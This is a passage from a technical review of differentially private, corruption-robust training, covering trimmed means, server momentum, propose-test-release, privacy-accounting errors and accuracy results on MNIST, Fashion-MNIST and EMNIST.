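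4. **Noise.** It adds Gaussian noise once and updates the model.

The noisy result r is already public and the same for every client, so only (1 − β)m can differ between neighbouring datasets. This lowers the sensitivity to (1 − β)·2C/(n − 2f).

The paper's main text prints a more complicated bound, in which ν is a number chosen so that n ≥ (2 + ν)f:

(1 − β) · (2C/n) · √(1 + 4(2 + ν)²/ν² · f/n)

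The proof in the appendix first derives the simple version and then loosens it to this one, which makes later formulas tidier but requires more noise. With 1,000 clients, the increase is 2% for f = 100, 12% for f = 250 and 28% for f = 400, so an implementation should use the simple version.

The formula for the noise over T rounds is also loose. It sets the multiplier to 2√(2T·ln(1/δ))/ε, which is 243 for 800 rounds, δ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 1. The Rényi accounting from which the formula is derived allows a multiplier of about 125. Someone who follows the formula therefore gets an ε of about 0.5 and adds about twice the noise needed for ε = 1.

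Even 125 is a lot. With f = 250, the noise on each coordinate of the trimmed mean has a standard deviation of 0.5C. The network in the paper's experiments has 26,010 parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about 80C per round, while the honest average has a length of at most C. Over 800 rounds, the noise adds up to about 2,270C and the signal to at most 800C. Adding rounds doesn't change this ratio, because each round then needs more noise. Having ten times as many clients, with the same share corrupted, would cut the noise to a tenth.

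### What no algorithm can avoid

Xiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Apart from constants, any algorithm that protects whole clients and tolerates f corrupted ones must, on some problem, end with a squared gradient of at least

(f/n)·G² + (1 + f/n) · d·G²·ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

Here d is the number of parameters and G² again measures the variance between honest clients. The first term is the error from corruption alone. The second is the error from privacy noise, which corruption increases in two ways: it multiplies the error by 1 + f/n, which is always below 1.5, and it leaves only n − f honest clients to mask each one's data. For the experiment's 1,000 clients, 250 corrupted, and 26,010 parameters, the two terms are 0.25·G² and about 0.53·G²/ε². The privacy term is larger for any ε below 1, the range the theorem covers.

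The bound does not depend on the number of records per client, because in the worst case all of a client's records are copies of one another and adding more makes no difference. When privacy protects whole clients, only adding more clients helps, whereas under record-level privacy with a curious server, adding records per worker was the most effective remedy.

For strongly convex losses, ByzULDP matches the lower bound up to constants and the ratio between the loss's largest and smallest curvature. The guarantee with a trusted server is also better than the best earlier guarantee without one, because the term that combines privacy and corruption is smaller by a factor of n. The trimmed mean is also much faster to compute than the robust rule behind that earlier guarantee.

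The theory is weaker for neural networks. The privacy error appears under a square root and no longer matches the lower bound, and the proof assumes that no gradient is ever longer than C. The constants are also very large. In the non-convex theorem, the error due to corruption is 23,625·κ·G², where κ is the robustness coefficient of the trimmed mean. Here κ is 4.5, which gives a bound of about 106,000·G². This bound shows how the error scales but can't be used to predict how accurate a trained network will be.

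### Whether server momentum is necessary

Xiang and colleagues call server momentum a structural requirement. Their argument starts from the fact that a fixed ε over T rounds forces the noise variance in each round to grow in proportion to T. Let η be the learning rate and L a limit on how fast gradients change as the parameters move. In their convergence bound for non-convex losses, the noise contributes an error proportional to

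(1 − β)² · T/(ηL)

If 1 − β is proportional to ηL, this becomes ηLT, which stays constant when η shrinks as 1/T. With β = 0 it is T/(ηL), which grows as T^1.5 for the usual η ∝ 1/√T, so the error bound increases without limit as training goes on.

That describes the bound, and the algorithm may do better. The theorem assumes that 1 − β is proportional to ηL, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold when β is set to 0.

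The role of server momentum is also simpler than the algorithm makes it look. Adding the same vector to every message and shrinking all messages by the same factor does not change their order in any coordinate. The server could just as well trim the original messages, add noise scaled to 2C/(n − 2f), and keep a running average of the noisy results:

r ← βr + (1 − β) · (trimmed mean + noise)

This gives the same r. The factor 1 − β lowers the sensitivity, but it shrinks the new signal just as much. The benefit comes from averaging over rounds, which reduces the noise just as the workers' momentum does with a curious server. With β = 0.85, the noise in r settles at 28% of its size in a single round. Any private training loop can average its noisy gradients this way, including one that protects single records, although the paper presents the lower sensitivity as something only user-level privacy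 makes possible.

### Accuracy with a quarter of the clients corrupted

The experiments used 1,000 clients, 250 of them corrupted, and a small convolutional network trained for 800 rounds on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Each client held images from only two of the ten classes, so honest gradients differed a lot. Xiang and colleagues tried four attacks:

- **A little is enough:** the corrupted clients send the honest average, shifted in each coordinate by a multiple of the honest standard deviation.
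- **Bit-flip:** they send the honest average with its sign reversed.
- **Mimic:** they all copy one honest client.
- **Inner-product manipulation:** they send a multiple of the honest average, chosen in each round to pull the server's result as far off as possible.

The table gives accuracy without privacy noise, averaged over the last 50 rounds and four random seeds. Centred clipping, one of the competing rules, limits how far each message can lie from the previous result.

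| Attack | MNIST, trimmed mean, no server momentum | MNIST, trimmed mean | MNIST, centred clipping | MNIST, coordinate-wise median | Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean, no server momentum | Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 80.7% | 83.3% | 88.4% | 21.6% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| Bit-flip | 67.5% | 87.1% | 89.4% | 84.8% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Mimic | 70.1% | 85.9% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
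| Inner-product manipulation | 73.6% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.1% | 60.9% | 74.8% |

Server momentum raised the trimmed mean's accuracy by 10 to 20 points in six of the eight comparisons and by about 2.5 points in the other two. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the shared vector brings the clients' messages closer together, which makes trimming more effective. But that vector doesn't change the order of the messages, so the smoothing over rounds is a more likely cause of the gain.

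Without noise, centred clipping was more accurate than the trimmed mean against every attack on MNIST, although the gaps were about the size of the variation between seeds. With noise, the trimmed mean was more accurate under attack than all the other robust rules, and only it and centred clipping reached a useful accuracy. Switching off server momentum sharply reduced the accuracy of both, in the worst cases by more than 30%.

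The sensitivities help explain the reversal. Centred clipping has a sensitivity of 2τ/n, where τ is the greatest distance it allows. The usual setting, τ = 10/(1 − α), gives 11.1 here, so the trimmed mean needs less noise whenever C is below 5.6. A smaller τ would narrow the gap, so the ranking depends partly on how the researchers tuned centred clipping.

The experiments hardly test the other half of the algorithm. In theory, α should be close to 1, so that clients average over many rounds, but the researchers set α to 0.1, so each message is 90% the latest gradient.

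### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

Even with a correct sensitivity, the privacy guarantee can fail if the rest of the code breaks the assumptions of the proof. One such error occurs in the last step of DP-SGD, where the algorithm divides the noisy sum by the batch size. The standard analysis covers only the noisy sum. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also analysed the division and found that it can reveal whether a record was in the dataset.

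If the code divides by the expected batch size qN, where N is the number of records, adding a record raises N by one and so shrinks the noise in the update. Going from four records to five shrinks it by 20%. An observer who sees an update with 26,010 coordinates has that many samples of the noise, enough to measure its standard deviation to within about 0.4%. The observer can then easily tell four records from five, however large σ is. This leak grows with the size of the model, whereas the standard guarantee does not depend on model size.

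Wang, Cui and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. They ran the code of four published methods for single training steps on four or five images, then used a statistical test to guess which dataset had produced the update. After 10,000 trials per setting, all four implementations leaked more than their stated guarantee allowed.

Such tiny datasets are the most favourable case for the attack, and auditing large ones took too much computation, so the effect on large datasets has to be estimated from theory. With 60,000 records, one record changes the noise by only 0.0017%, while a model with 1,485,217 parameters lets an observer measure the noise to within about 0.06% per step. A single step therefore reveals almost nothing, but after 10,000 steps the difference adds up to about 2.9 standard deviations, ignoring the uncertainty about which examples were in each batch. For datasets of this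 size, Wang, Cui and colleagues derive per-step guarantees that are noticeably weaker than the stated ones when the code divides by qN. These weaker guarantees prove a violation only when every batch contains the whole dataset, and otherwise show only that one is possible.

Recent releases of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, round the expected batch size down. Most pairs of neighbouring datasets then share a divisor, which removes the problem for them, but it gets much worse for the rest. With q = 0.005, for example, 59,999 records give a divisor of 299 and 60,000 give 300. The noise then differs by 0.33%, nearly six times the measurement error of the larger model in a single step. Such pairs are rare, but they still break the guarantee because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbours.

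Under the add-or-remove definition, the number of records in a dataset is private, because someone who knows all but one of them can infer from the total whether the last one is there. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) raised the same problem earlier and found no agreed best practice for handling it.

The remedy is to divide by a constant fixed before looking at the data. Dividing the results from both neighbouring datasets by the same number reveals nothing new. Trimming makes it easy to repeat the error, because the obvious way to turn a trimmed sum into a mean is to divide by the number of gradients that remain, which varies from batch to batch under random sampling. For an expected batch of 256 and F = 64, the code should always divide by 192, even when the batch contains 240 or 270 examples.

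### Mixing two kinds of neighbour

Another mistake is easy to make with the two trimming rules, because their simplest sensitivity bounds use different definitions of neighbouring datasets. The bound R for norm-based trimming applies when a record is added or removed, while the bound 2C/(n − 2f) for the coordinate-wise rule applies when a record is replaced. Wang and colleagues use both definitions in a single paper, introducing differential privacy in terms of replaced data and then defining it by adding and removing records.

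*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) states that an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private for adding or removing a record is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)·δ)-private for replacing one. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee for replacement has ε = 2 and δ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 8 and the same initial δ, it has ε = 16 and δ = 0.03, which is a very weak guarantee. A privacy accountant that analyses replacement directly can give tighter bounds than this general rule.

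The difference matters when membership is not secret. Everyone may know that a patient was in the hospital's dataset, but the diagnosis still needs protection. Changing the diagnosis replaces a record, so the ε for replacement applies. Most libraries, including Opacus, instead report the smaller ε for adding or removing a record.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) built attacks to check whether the gap is real. In one, they found the parameter that changed least during normal training and inserted an artificial gradient of length C that pushed only this parameter, upwards in one dataset and downwards in the other. They then tried to tell from the final model which way the gradient had pushed. The attacks extracted more information than the add-or-remove figure permits, but stayed within the limit for replacement.

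The sampling method must also fit the definition of privacy. If each record enters the batch independently, the batch size is random, and the standard proof that sampling improves privacy works for adding or removing a record. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) shows that the same proof technique fails for replacing a record, where the existing bounds are cumbersome. Fixed-size batches suit replacement but not add-or-remove privacy, under which the dataset isn't guaranteed to hold enough records to fill a batch.

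For norm-based trimming, the consistent choice is independent sampling, a noise scale of σR and an add-or-remove accountant. ByzULDP is also consistent, but its privacy analysis replaces one client among a fixed number, and it claims no privacy amplification from sampling because all clients take part in every round. A comparison of trimmed and untrimmed training should also use the same accountant for both, as *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting* recommends for private methods in general. Otherwise, any difference in accuracy may be due only to how the privacy loss was calculated.

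### Using a median instead

The median is a very bad choice for privacy, although it may look safer against corruption because it is the most heavily trimmed mean possible. Xiang and colleagues give an example with five clients, three of which send (C, 0, …, 0) and two (−C, 0, …, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (C, 0, …, 0). If one of the three switches to (−C, 0, …, 0), the median also changes to (−C, 0, …, 0), moving by 2C. The same can happen with 1,001 clients split 501 to 500, so the sensitivity does not fall as more clients join.

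The paper lists the median's sensitivity as 2C√d, which would be 323C for the network with 26,010 parameters and is far too high. With an odd number of clients, the median is a trimmed mean with one value left in each coordinate, so n − 2f = 1 and the bound for trimmed means gives 2C. The example shows that the median can reach this bound, so 2C is exact.

That is still about 500 times the sensitivity of the trimmed mean with 1,000 clients and f = 250, so the server would have to add 500 times as much noise. Two other robust rules also have a sensitivity of 2C: the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all messages, and Krum, which picks the single message closest to its neighbours. All three rules can switch from one group of clients to the other when a single client changes its message, whereas a trimmed mean that keeps 500 values moves by at most 1/500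 of that change.

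## Adding less noise when few gradients are long

In most batches, the largest effect one record can have on the trimmed sum is much smaller than R, the sum's global sensitivity. But scaling the noise directly to this smaller effect would leak information about the data. Propose-test-release avoids this by fixing a limit on the effect in advance and then checking privately whether the batch meets it.

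### Propose-test-release

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) introduced the method for robust statistics such as the median, which a few unusual records hardly change. Suppose a dataset has 101 values spaced 0.01 apart from 0.5 to 1.5, and a record may take any value from 0 to 100. Replacing one record moves the median by at most 0.01, but the median's global sensitivity is 100. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the method works as follows.

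1. **Propose.** Without looking at the data, the analyst proposes a limit β on the local sensitivity, for example 0.2.
2. **Test.** The algorithm finds the smallest number of records that would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded β. Here it is 20, because a gap wider than 0.2 can open beside the median only if 20 values move out of the way. The algorithm adds Laplace noise, which has exponentially falling tails, with a scale of 1/ε. It compares the result with ln(1/δ)/ε, or 11.5.
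3. **Release.** If the noisy number is above 11.5, as it almost always is here, the algorithm releases the median plus Laplace noise with a scale of β/ε, or 0.2. Otherwise it refuses to answer.

Noise scaled to the global sensitivity would have had a scale of 100.

Changing one record changes the number in the test by at most 1, whatever the statistic, so noise with a scale of 1/ε makes the test private. If the proposed limit is too low for the data, the number is 0, and the noise raises it above the threshold with probability δ/2. *Generalized PTR* (Redberg, Zhu and Wang, 2023) gives a privacy guarantee of (2ε, δ) for the whole procedure, with one ε for the test and one for the release.

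Computing the number of records is usually the hard part, because the algorithm may have to search an enormous set of possible datasets. Redberg and colleagues say the test takes too much computation for all but a few simple queries. *Differentially Private and Scalable Estimation of the Network Principal Component* (2025) faces the same difficulty with graphs. For the trimmed sum, however, the test takes almost no computation.

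### Counting the long gradients

In the earlier batch with lengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, where R = 1 and F = 2, adding a long gradient puts the gradient of length 0.9 back into the trimmed sum. No other change to one record moves the sum further, so the local sensitivity is 0.9, the length of the shortest dropped gradient.

The shortest dropped gradient is the F-th longest in the batch, so the local sensitivity exceeds a proposed limit τ exactly when at least F gradients are longer than τ.

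Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the local sensitivity after r records are added to or removed from a batch. With the original m gradients sorted from shortest to longest, the bound is the length of g₍m−F+1+r₎ if r is below F, and R otherwise. Adding gradients of the greatest possible length raises the sensitivity most, because each one moves the cutoff up by one place in the original ranking.

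The safety margin Δ is the smallest r for which this length exceeds τ. If K gradients are longer than τ, they fill the last K places in the ranking, starting at m − K + 1. The cutoff reaches them when r = F − K, so

Δ = F − K if K ≤ F, and Δ = 0 otherwise

Wang and colleagues describe a search that tries r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the formula reduces it to a single count. The formula also shows why they do not apply the test to ordinary SGD. One added gradient of length R always moves a plain sum by R, so the margin would always be 0.

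### One training step

Wang and colleagues call their method TSGD+PTR when it includes a test for whether less noise can be added. Before training, the engineer chooses a limit τ below R, a noise scale b for the test, and a small probability δ₀ that the test passes when it should not.

1. **Clip.** The server clips every gradient to length R.
2. **Measure.** It counts the gradients longer than τ and computes the margin Δ.
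3. **Hide the margin.** It adds Laplace noise with scale b, which gives the noisy margin Δ̂.
4. **Compare.** It checks whether Δ̂ is above b·ln(1/(2δ₀)). Laplace noise alone exceeds this threshold with probability δ₀.
5. **Release.** If the test passes, the server releases the trimmed sum plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of στ on each coordinate. If the test fails, it releases the sum of all the clipped gradients, without trimming, plus noise with a standard deviation of σR.

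Unlike the original method, this one never refuses to answer, so every step produces an update.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set b = 1 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁸, which gives a threshold of 17.7. The table shows the test applied to a batch of 256 with F = 64.

| Gradients longer than τ | Safety margin | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | almost 100% |
| 26 | 38 | almost 100% |
| 42 | 22 | 99.3% |
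| 46 | 18 | 62% |
| 47 | 17 | 24% |
| 51 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 64 or more | 0 | 0.000001% |

If 20% of the batch is corrupt and all 51 of those gradients are long, the test fails more than 99% of the time, even if every honest gradient is short. The server then adds up all 256 gradients, including the 51 corrupted ones at full clipped length, which trimming with F = 64 would have removed. So this version stops trimming in the batches that contain the largest number of long corrupted gradients.

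Wang and colleagues chose the untrimmed sum to keep long honest gradients, which often come from examples that the model still gets wrong and are needed for training. They expect F to exceed the number of corrupted gradients, so a failed test should mean that many honest gradients are long too. But the test only counts long gradients and does not distinguish honest ones from corrupted ones.

An engineer who is more worried about corruption can release the trimmed sum even when the test fails, with noise of σR. The general form of the algorithm allows this, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the trimmed sum's global sensitivity is also R.

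Larger batches can pass the test with a larger share of long gradients, because the threshold stays at 17.7 whatever the batch size. With m = 1,024 and F = 256, a batch can contain up to 234 long gradients (23%) and still pass 99% of the time. With m = 256, it can contain up to 42 (16%).

A correct pass also solves the earlier problem of ties caused by clipping. After a correct pass, fewer than F gradients are longer than τ, so trimming removes all of them, including every gradient that clipping had shortened to R. Each surviving corrupted gradient therefore has length at most τ.

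### How much noise the test saves

The test uses part of the privacy budget, so the tested version needs a larger noise multiplier than the worst-case version. For the digit dataset MNIST and for EMNIST, Wang and colleagues used R = 1 and τ = 0.5. They set σ to 1.1 in the tested version and 0.7 in the worst-case version to make the privacy loss per step about equal. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the sum. Its last column shows how often the test must pass for the tested version to have a lower average noise variance than the worst-case version.

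| Experiment | Test passed | Test failed | Worst-case version | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and EMNIST | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained networks | 6.6 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 52% |

On MNIST, the noise falls by 21% when the test passes and rises by 57% when it fails. When the test fails, the step also sums more gradients, which offsets some of the extra noise.

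A simpler way to reduce the noise is to clip at τ from the start. With R = 0.5, the worst-case version would add noise of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on every step, without any test. If it used the same F and sorted the gradients by their original lengths, it would release the same trimmed sum as the tested version does after a correct pass, but with noise of 0.35 instead of 0.55. The sums would match because every surviving gradient is already shorter than 0.5.

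When the test fails, the tested version counts a long honest gradient at up to length 1 and adds noise of 1.1. Clipping at 0.5 would halve that gradient's length but reduce the noise to about a third. It would also cause more distortion, because long gradients would lose more of their weight relative to short ones. Wang and colleagues used the same R for both versions, so their experiments do not show whether the test is better than a lower clipping bound.

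### Adjusting F during training

The number of long gradients changes as the model learns, so a fixed F may be too low at one stage and too high at another. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust F after each step based on the test result. This causes no further privacy loss because the noisy margin is already private.

The paper gives two opposite rules for adjusting F. In the main text and the pseudocode, F rises after a failed test and falls after a passed one. In the appendix on experimental settings, the rule is reversed, and F changes by 2% of the batch size each time.

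The pseudocode's rule is stable. When the test fails, F rises until the margin is large enough to pass, and then F falls. With 51 long gradients, F stays near 69 (51 plus the threshold of 17.7). On clean data with no long gradients, F stays near 18.

This rule implies that about half the steps go untrimmed in the long run. F rises only after the test fails, and it can stay in a limited range only if it rises about as often as it falls. This is an inference from the pseudocode, since Wang and colleagues do not report how often the test passed. It assumes that F rises and falls by equal amounts, and that there are enough short gradients for a higher F to make the test pass.

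When half the tests fail, the tested version's root-mean-square noise on MNIST is 0.87, compared with 0.7 in the worst-case version. Its noise is also higher on average in the small CIFAR-10 network, and about equal in the pre-trained networks. So if the experiments followed the pseudocode, less noise is unlikely to explain the higher accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for the tested version. A more likely explanation is that long gradients return to the sum after each failed test.

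The appendix's rule is unstable. If F starts at 64 and the test passes, F rises, which makes the next pass more likely. After about 38 passes, F reaches 256 and trimming drops the whole batch. If the test fails, F falls to 0 in about 13 steps and almost never recovers, which leaves DP-SGD with an unnecessary test. The tested version did better than DP-SGD in most comparisons on corrupted data, so F probably did not behave this way. The most likely explanation is that the appendix has the increase and decrease swapped.

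Changing F by unequal steps would reduce the number of untrimmed updates. If F rises by nine after a failure and falls by one after a pass, the rises and falls balance when 10% of tests fail. The root-mean-square noise on MNIST would then be about 0.63, lower than in the worst-case version. As before, F would have to move by fixed numbers, not by percentages of the actual batch size.

### What a step costs in privacy

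The privacy proof compares two neighbouring batches and has to cover two cases.

If the local sensitivity exceeds τ in both batches, the margin is 0 in both, so the noisy margin has the same distribution whichever batch the server used. The test can still pass falsely, with probability δ₀, and the server then adds noise of στ to a sum that may differ between the batches by as much as R.

In the other case, at least one batch has a local sensitivity of τ or less. The trimmed sums then differ by at most τ, so the noise is large enough whether the test passes or fails. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from the Gaussian noise and the test.

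The Rényi loss of a step at order α is at most the larger of these two amounts:

false pass: 1/(α − 1) · ln[(1 − δ₀) · e^(α(α−1)/(2σ²)) + δ₀ · e^(α(α−1)R²/(2σ²τ²))]

valid limit: α/(2σ²) + L(α)

L(α) is the loss from the Laplace noise:

L(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln[α/(2α − 1) · e^((α−1)/b) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−α/b)]

For the MNIST settings at order 2, the Gaussian noise adds 0.83 to the privacy loss and the test adds 0.62, or 43% of the 1.45 total. The false-pass amount is only 0.83 because a probability of 10⁻⁸ hardly affects the average.

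False passes matter more if τ is small. With τ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the false-pass amount at order 2 rises to about 64, because noise of 0.11 would hide almost none of a change of 1 in the sum. An engineer can reduce δ₀ to compensate, but this raises the threshold and makes the test harder to pass.

A direct (ε, δ) analysis accounts for false passes less efficiently than the Rényi bound, which weights the privacy loss from a false pass by its probability. The direct analysis treats a false pass as exposing everything, so it adds δ₀ to δ at every step. With δ₀ = 10⁻⁸ and no allowance for random sampling, these additions total 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 steps, before counting the Gaussian noise's own δ.

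For a single step with δ₀ far below δ, the direct analysis can still give the smaller ε, because converting a Rényi loss to ε wastes a little. Wang and colleagues found that the Rényi bound was better when δ₀ was close to δ, and also over many steps. (They print the direct cost of the Laplace noise as e^(1/b), but it should be 1/b, which is 1 instead of 2.7 for b = 1.)

*Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (Koskela, Redberg and Wang, 2024) states that propose-test-release does not satisfy Rényi differential privacy. This is true of the original method when a statistic has no finite global sensitivity, because a single false pass could then reveal an unlimited amount. Wang and colleagues can give a Rényi bound because clipping limits the damage from a false pass to R.

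### Random batches and a test on the same data

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss, but the test makes the reduction harder to calculate. The noisy margin and the noisy sum come from the same batch, so an observer can use the margin to infer something about which records were in it. With 60,000 records and batches of about 256, each record has a 0.43% chance of inclusion. Given the noisy margin, this chance can rise to 1.15% for b = 1. An accountant that treats the sum as coming from a fresh random batch would therefore understate the loss.

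Huang and Xie (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD*, found this error in DPSUR, an algorithm that keeps an update only if a noisy test on validation data shows an improvement. DPSUR's privacy analysis assumed that every record had the same chance q of being in an accepted batch, but a record that helps its batch pass the test appears in accepted batches more often. In Huang and Xie's bound, the chance grows by a factor of about 3.2 if the test noise has a standard deviation equal to both the largest effect of one record and the greatest distance to the threshold.

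Wang and colleagues avoid the error by analysing the margin and the sum together. But their theorem for random batches requires noise of at least 4 times the global sensitivity after both a pass and a failure. The MNIST experiments used 0.55 and 1.1, so the theorem does not cover them. Applying a general sampling bound to the Rényi loss of the whole step is a safe alternative, but Wang and colleagues found that it gives a much larger loss. The formula in their main text also omits a division by σ² that appears in the appendix, so an implementation should follow the appendix.

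Keeping the noisy margin secret does not obviously help. Wang and colleagues tried to prove a better bound for that variant and got a worse one. The engineer would also lose the information needed to adjust F or notice that the test almost always fails.

### Whether training still converges

Wang and colleagues also prove that the tested version converges when up to F of n gradients are corrupt, for any F below n/2. The informal theorem requires only a loss whose gradients have limited length. The formal version also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, honest gradients to be correct on average with limited variance, and no random sampling.

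These assumptions are already very restrictive. If λ is the lowest curvature of the loss, the gradient at a distance r from the minimum is at least λr long. If no gradient can be longer than R, the model can never be further than R/λ from the minimum, so a guarantee is useful only if it bounds the distance more tightly than that.

The proof for the untrimmed branch starts by stating that no gradients are corrupted in this case. Nothing in the algorithm ensures this, and a test can fail because of corrupted gradients. Fortunately, the calculation that follows does not rely on the statement. It still allows F corrupted gradients to push the model away with a total strength of FR, while n − F honest gradients pull it back with at least (n − F)·λr. Leaving noise aside, the honest gradients prevail when

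r > FR / ((n − F)·λ)

With n = 256 and F = 64, this distance is R/(3λ). In the trimmed branch, trimming may have removed F honest gradients, so the proof counts only n − 2F honest gradients and the distance is R/(2λ). The theorem therefore gives a better guarantee for steps without trimming. In both branches, the limit on the corrupted gradients comes from clipping.

Using the test result in the proof could give a smaller distance for the trimmed branch. After a correct pass, the surviving corrupted gradients have length at most τ, so with τ = R/2 the distance would fall to R/(4λ).

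The theorem covers F < n/2 but is useful only for F < n/3. When F reaches n/3, the distance for the trimmed branch is R/λ, which the assumptions already guarantee. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues for norm-based trimming without privacy has the same upper limit.

The proof has several smaller problems:

- It requires the noise after a pass to be at least 0.87 times the noise after a failure, for n = 256 and F = 64. The MNIST experiments used a ratio of 0.5. The condition only serves to show that failed steps do not have the larger error, so a proof that used the larger of the two errors would not need it.
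- It uses a learning rate after failed tests that is (n − F)/n times the normal one, or three quarters in this example. The pseudocode uses the same learning rate for both.
- For the untrimmed branch, it limits the sum of the squared lengths of the corrupted gradients to FR, but the correct limit is FR². With R = 3, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the printed value is too small by a factor of three.
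- It treats the honest gradients that survive trimming as correct on average. But trimming keeps the shorter ones, so their average can differ from the true gradient.

The first three are easy to repair, but the last would need a new argument because the difference depends on how the lengths of honest gradients relate to their directions.

### Choosing the limit

The engineer still has to propose a good τ. If it is too low, the test keeps failing, and if it is too high, passing the test reduces the noise only a little. Each value tried on the private data uses up privacy budget, unless the server keeps all but the best result secret.

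Redberg and colleagues use private selection to do this. Their algorithm runs a random number of trials, each with a randomly chosen candidate value, and outputs only the best-scoring result. If each trial is ε-private with δ = 0, the whole search is 3ε-private, however many candidates there are.

For trials with a positive δ, Redberg and colleagues rely on an earlier bound in which the total δ grows with the square root of each trial's δ. Koskela and colleagues improved on it. For m expected trials, each (ε, δ)-private, one version of their bound is

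(3ε + mδ, mδ)

For example, an expected ten trials, each with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, give a total ε of about 6 and a δ of 10⁻⁵. They also derived a tighter calculation that uses δ at more than one value of ε. In one DP-SGD example, it allowed about three times as many trials as Rényi accounting for the same privacy loss. Even so, the search adds a lot of privacy loss just to choose τ. Public data that resembles the private data would provide a starting value with no privacy loss.

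The server could adjust τ during training instead of F. The noisy margin already gives an estimate of how many gradients are longer than τ, as long as that number is below F. The privacy accountant would then have to use each step's τ, because the privacy loss from a false pass depends on τ.

*Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (Sopa, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids proposing a limit. It estimates the mean of a set of vectors, one per user, such as the coefficients of a regression on each user's data. The algorithm starts with a very large ball and repeats a private test.

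1. It centres a ball of half the previous radius on the latest private estimate of the mean.
2. It counts the users inside the ball and adds Gaussian noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is high enough, it computes a new private mean from the users inside. The smaller radius means that this mean needs less noise.
4. If the count is too low, it returns to the last ball that passed and releases a final estimate from it.

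Sopa and colleagues describe this as an automated, iterative form of propose-test-release. Ten rounds can shrink the radius by a factor of about 1,000, so choosing a very large starting radius to be safe does little harm.

However, the test tolerates few outliers. With 1,000 users, ten rounds, a privacy parameter of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the noisy count must reach about 977. If 10% of the vectors are corrupt and far away, the algorithm stops before the ball excludes them, so the final mean still includes them and has noise scaled to the larger ball. The method suits data that is mostly clean but has an unknown spread. Using it in SGD would also use some of the privacy budget on several tests at every training step.

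### Testing the privacy loss instead

Generalized propose-test-release, the main contribution of Redberg and colleagues, replaces the test of local sensitivity with a test of the privacy loss on the actual dataset. The algorithm privately computes an upper limit on this loss and runs the proposed mechanism only if the limit is within the privacy budget. The method also works for mechanisms that do not add noise to a result, such as drawing regression parameters at random from a suitable distribution, where the local sensitivity of the best-fitting parameters can be infinite.

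Redberg and colleagues applied the idea to PATE, a training method in which many "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the private data, vote on labels for public examples. A "student" model then learns from the noisy votes. When the teachers agree strongly, one record can hardly change the outcome, and the actual privacy loss is far below the worst case. Redberg and colleagues trained 400 teachers on MNIST and labelled 200 images. They tested the total privacy loss once, after all the votes, whereas Wang and colleagues test every step. The method used less privacy budget than the worst-case analysis when the teachers mostly agreed, but lost this advantage at higher noise levels when they often disagreed.

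Redberg and colleagues acknowledge that each new use of their method needs its own analysis of the privacy loss on a particular dataset. No ready-made analysis exists for trimmed SGD, so someone would first have to derive that loss for a whole training run.

*Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) adds a random step after propose-test-release that turns its (ε, δ) guarantee into one with δ = 0.

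## Comparing accuracy on clean and corrupted data

Adding less noise is worthwhile only if it makes the trained model more accurate. The most direct measurement is still the 2022 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained the same small network with DP-SGD, the worst-case noise version and the tested noise version, on both clean and corrupted data. Nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest later test, in *Giskard* (2026), also used EMNIST, with 24% of participants corrupt, four attacks and three privacy budgets. Adding noise after robust aggregation preserved much more accuracy than adding it before, but the test did not compare training with and without trimming.

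### How the experiment worked

The main comparison used 145,600 EMNIST images of handwritten letters in 26 classes. Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch, with batches of 256, a clipping bound of R = 1 and a learning rate of 0.15. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds. They corrupted 0%, 10% or 20% of the examples in one of three ways:

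- **Labels:** they changed the label at random.
- **Inputs:** they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 100 to the image.
- **Gradients:** they computed the gradient correctly and then added the same kind of noise to it.

The worst-case version always dropped the longest quarter of the batch, or 64 gradients, while the tested version adjusted F as it went.

Wang and colleagues list only one noise multiplier per method for each dataset, so a larger ε must mean longer training. The results at ε = 2 and ε = 2.5 therefore come from two points in the same training procedure, possibly even in the same runs.

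### Three methods on EMNIST

The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Corruption | DP-SGD, ε = 2 | Worst-case noise, ε = 2 | Tested noise, ε = 2 | DP-SGD, ε = 2.5 | Worst-case noise, ε = 2.5 | Tested noise, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.29 | 72.94 | 76.44 | 83.06 | 79.15 | 81.02 |
| Labels, 10% | 74.80 | 72.60 | 75.66 | 79.30 | 79.38 | 80.63 |
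| Labels, 20% | 71.42 | 70.03 | 72.62 | 77.43 | 77.48 | 79.19 |
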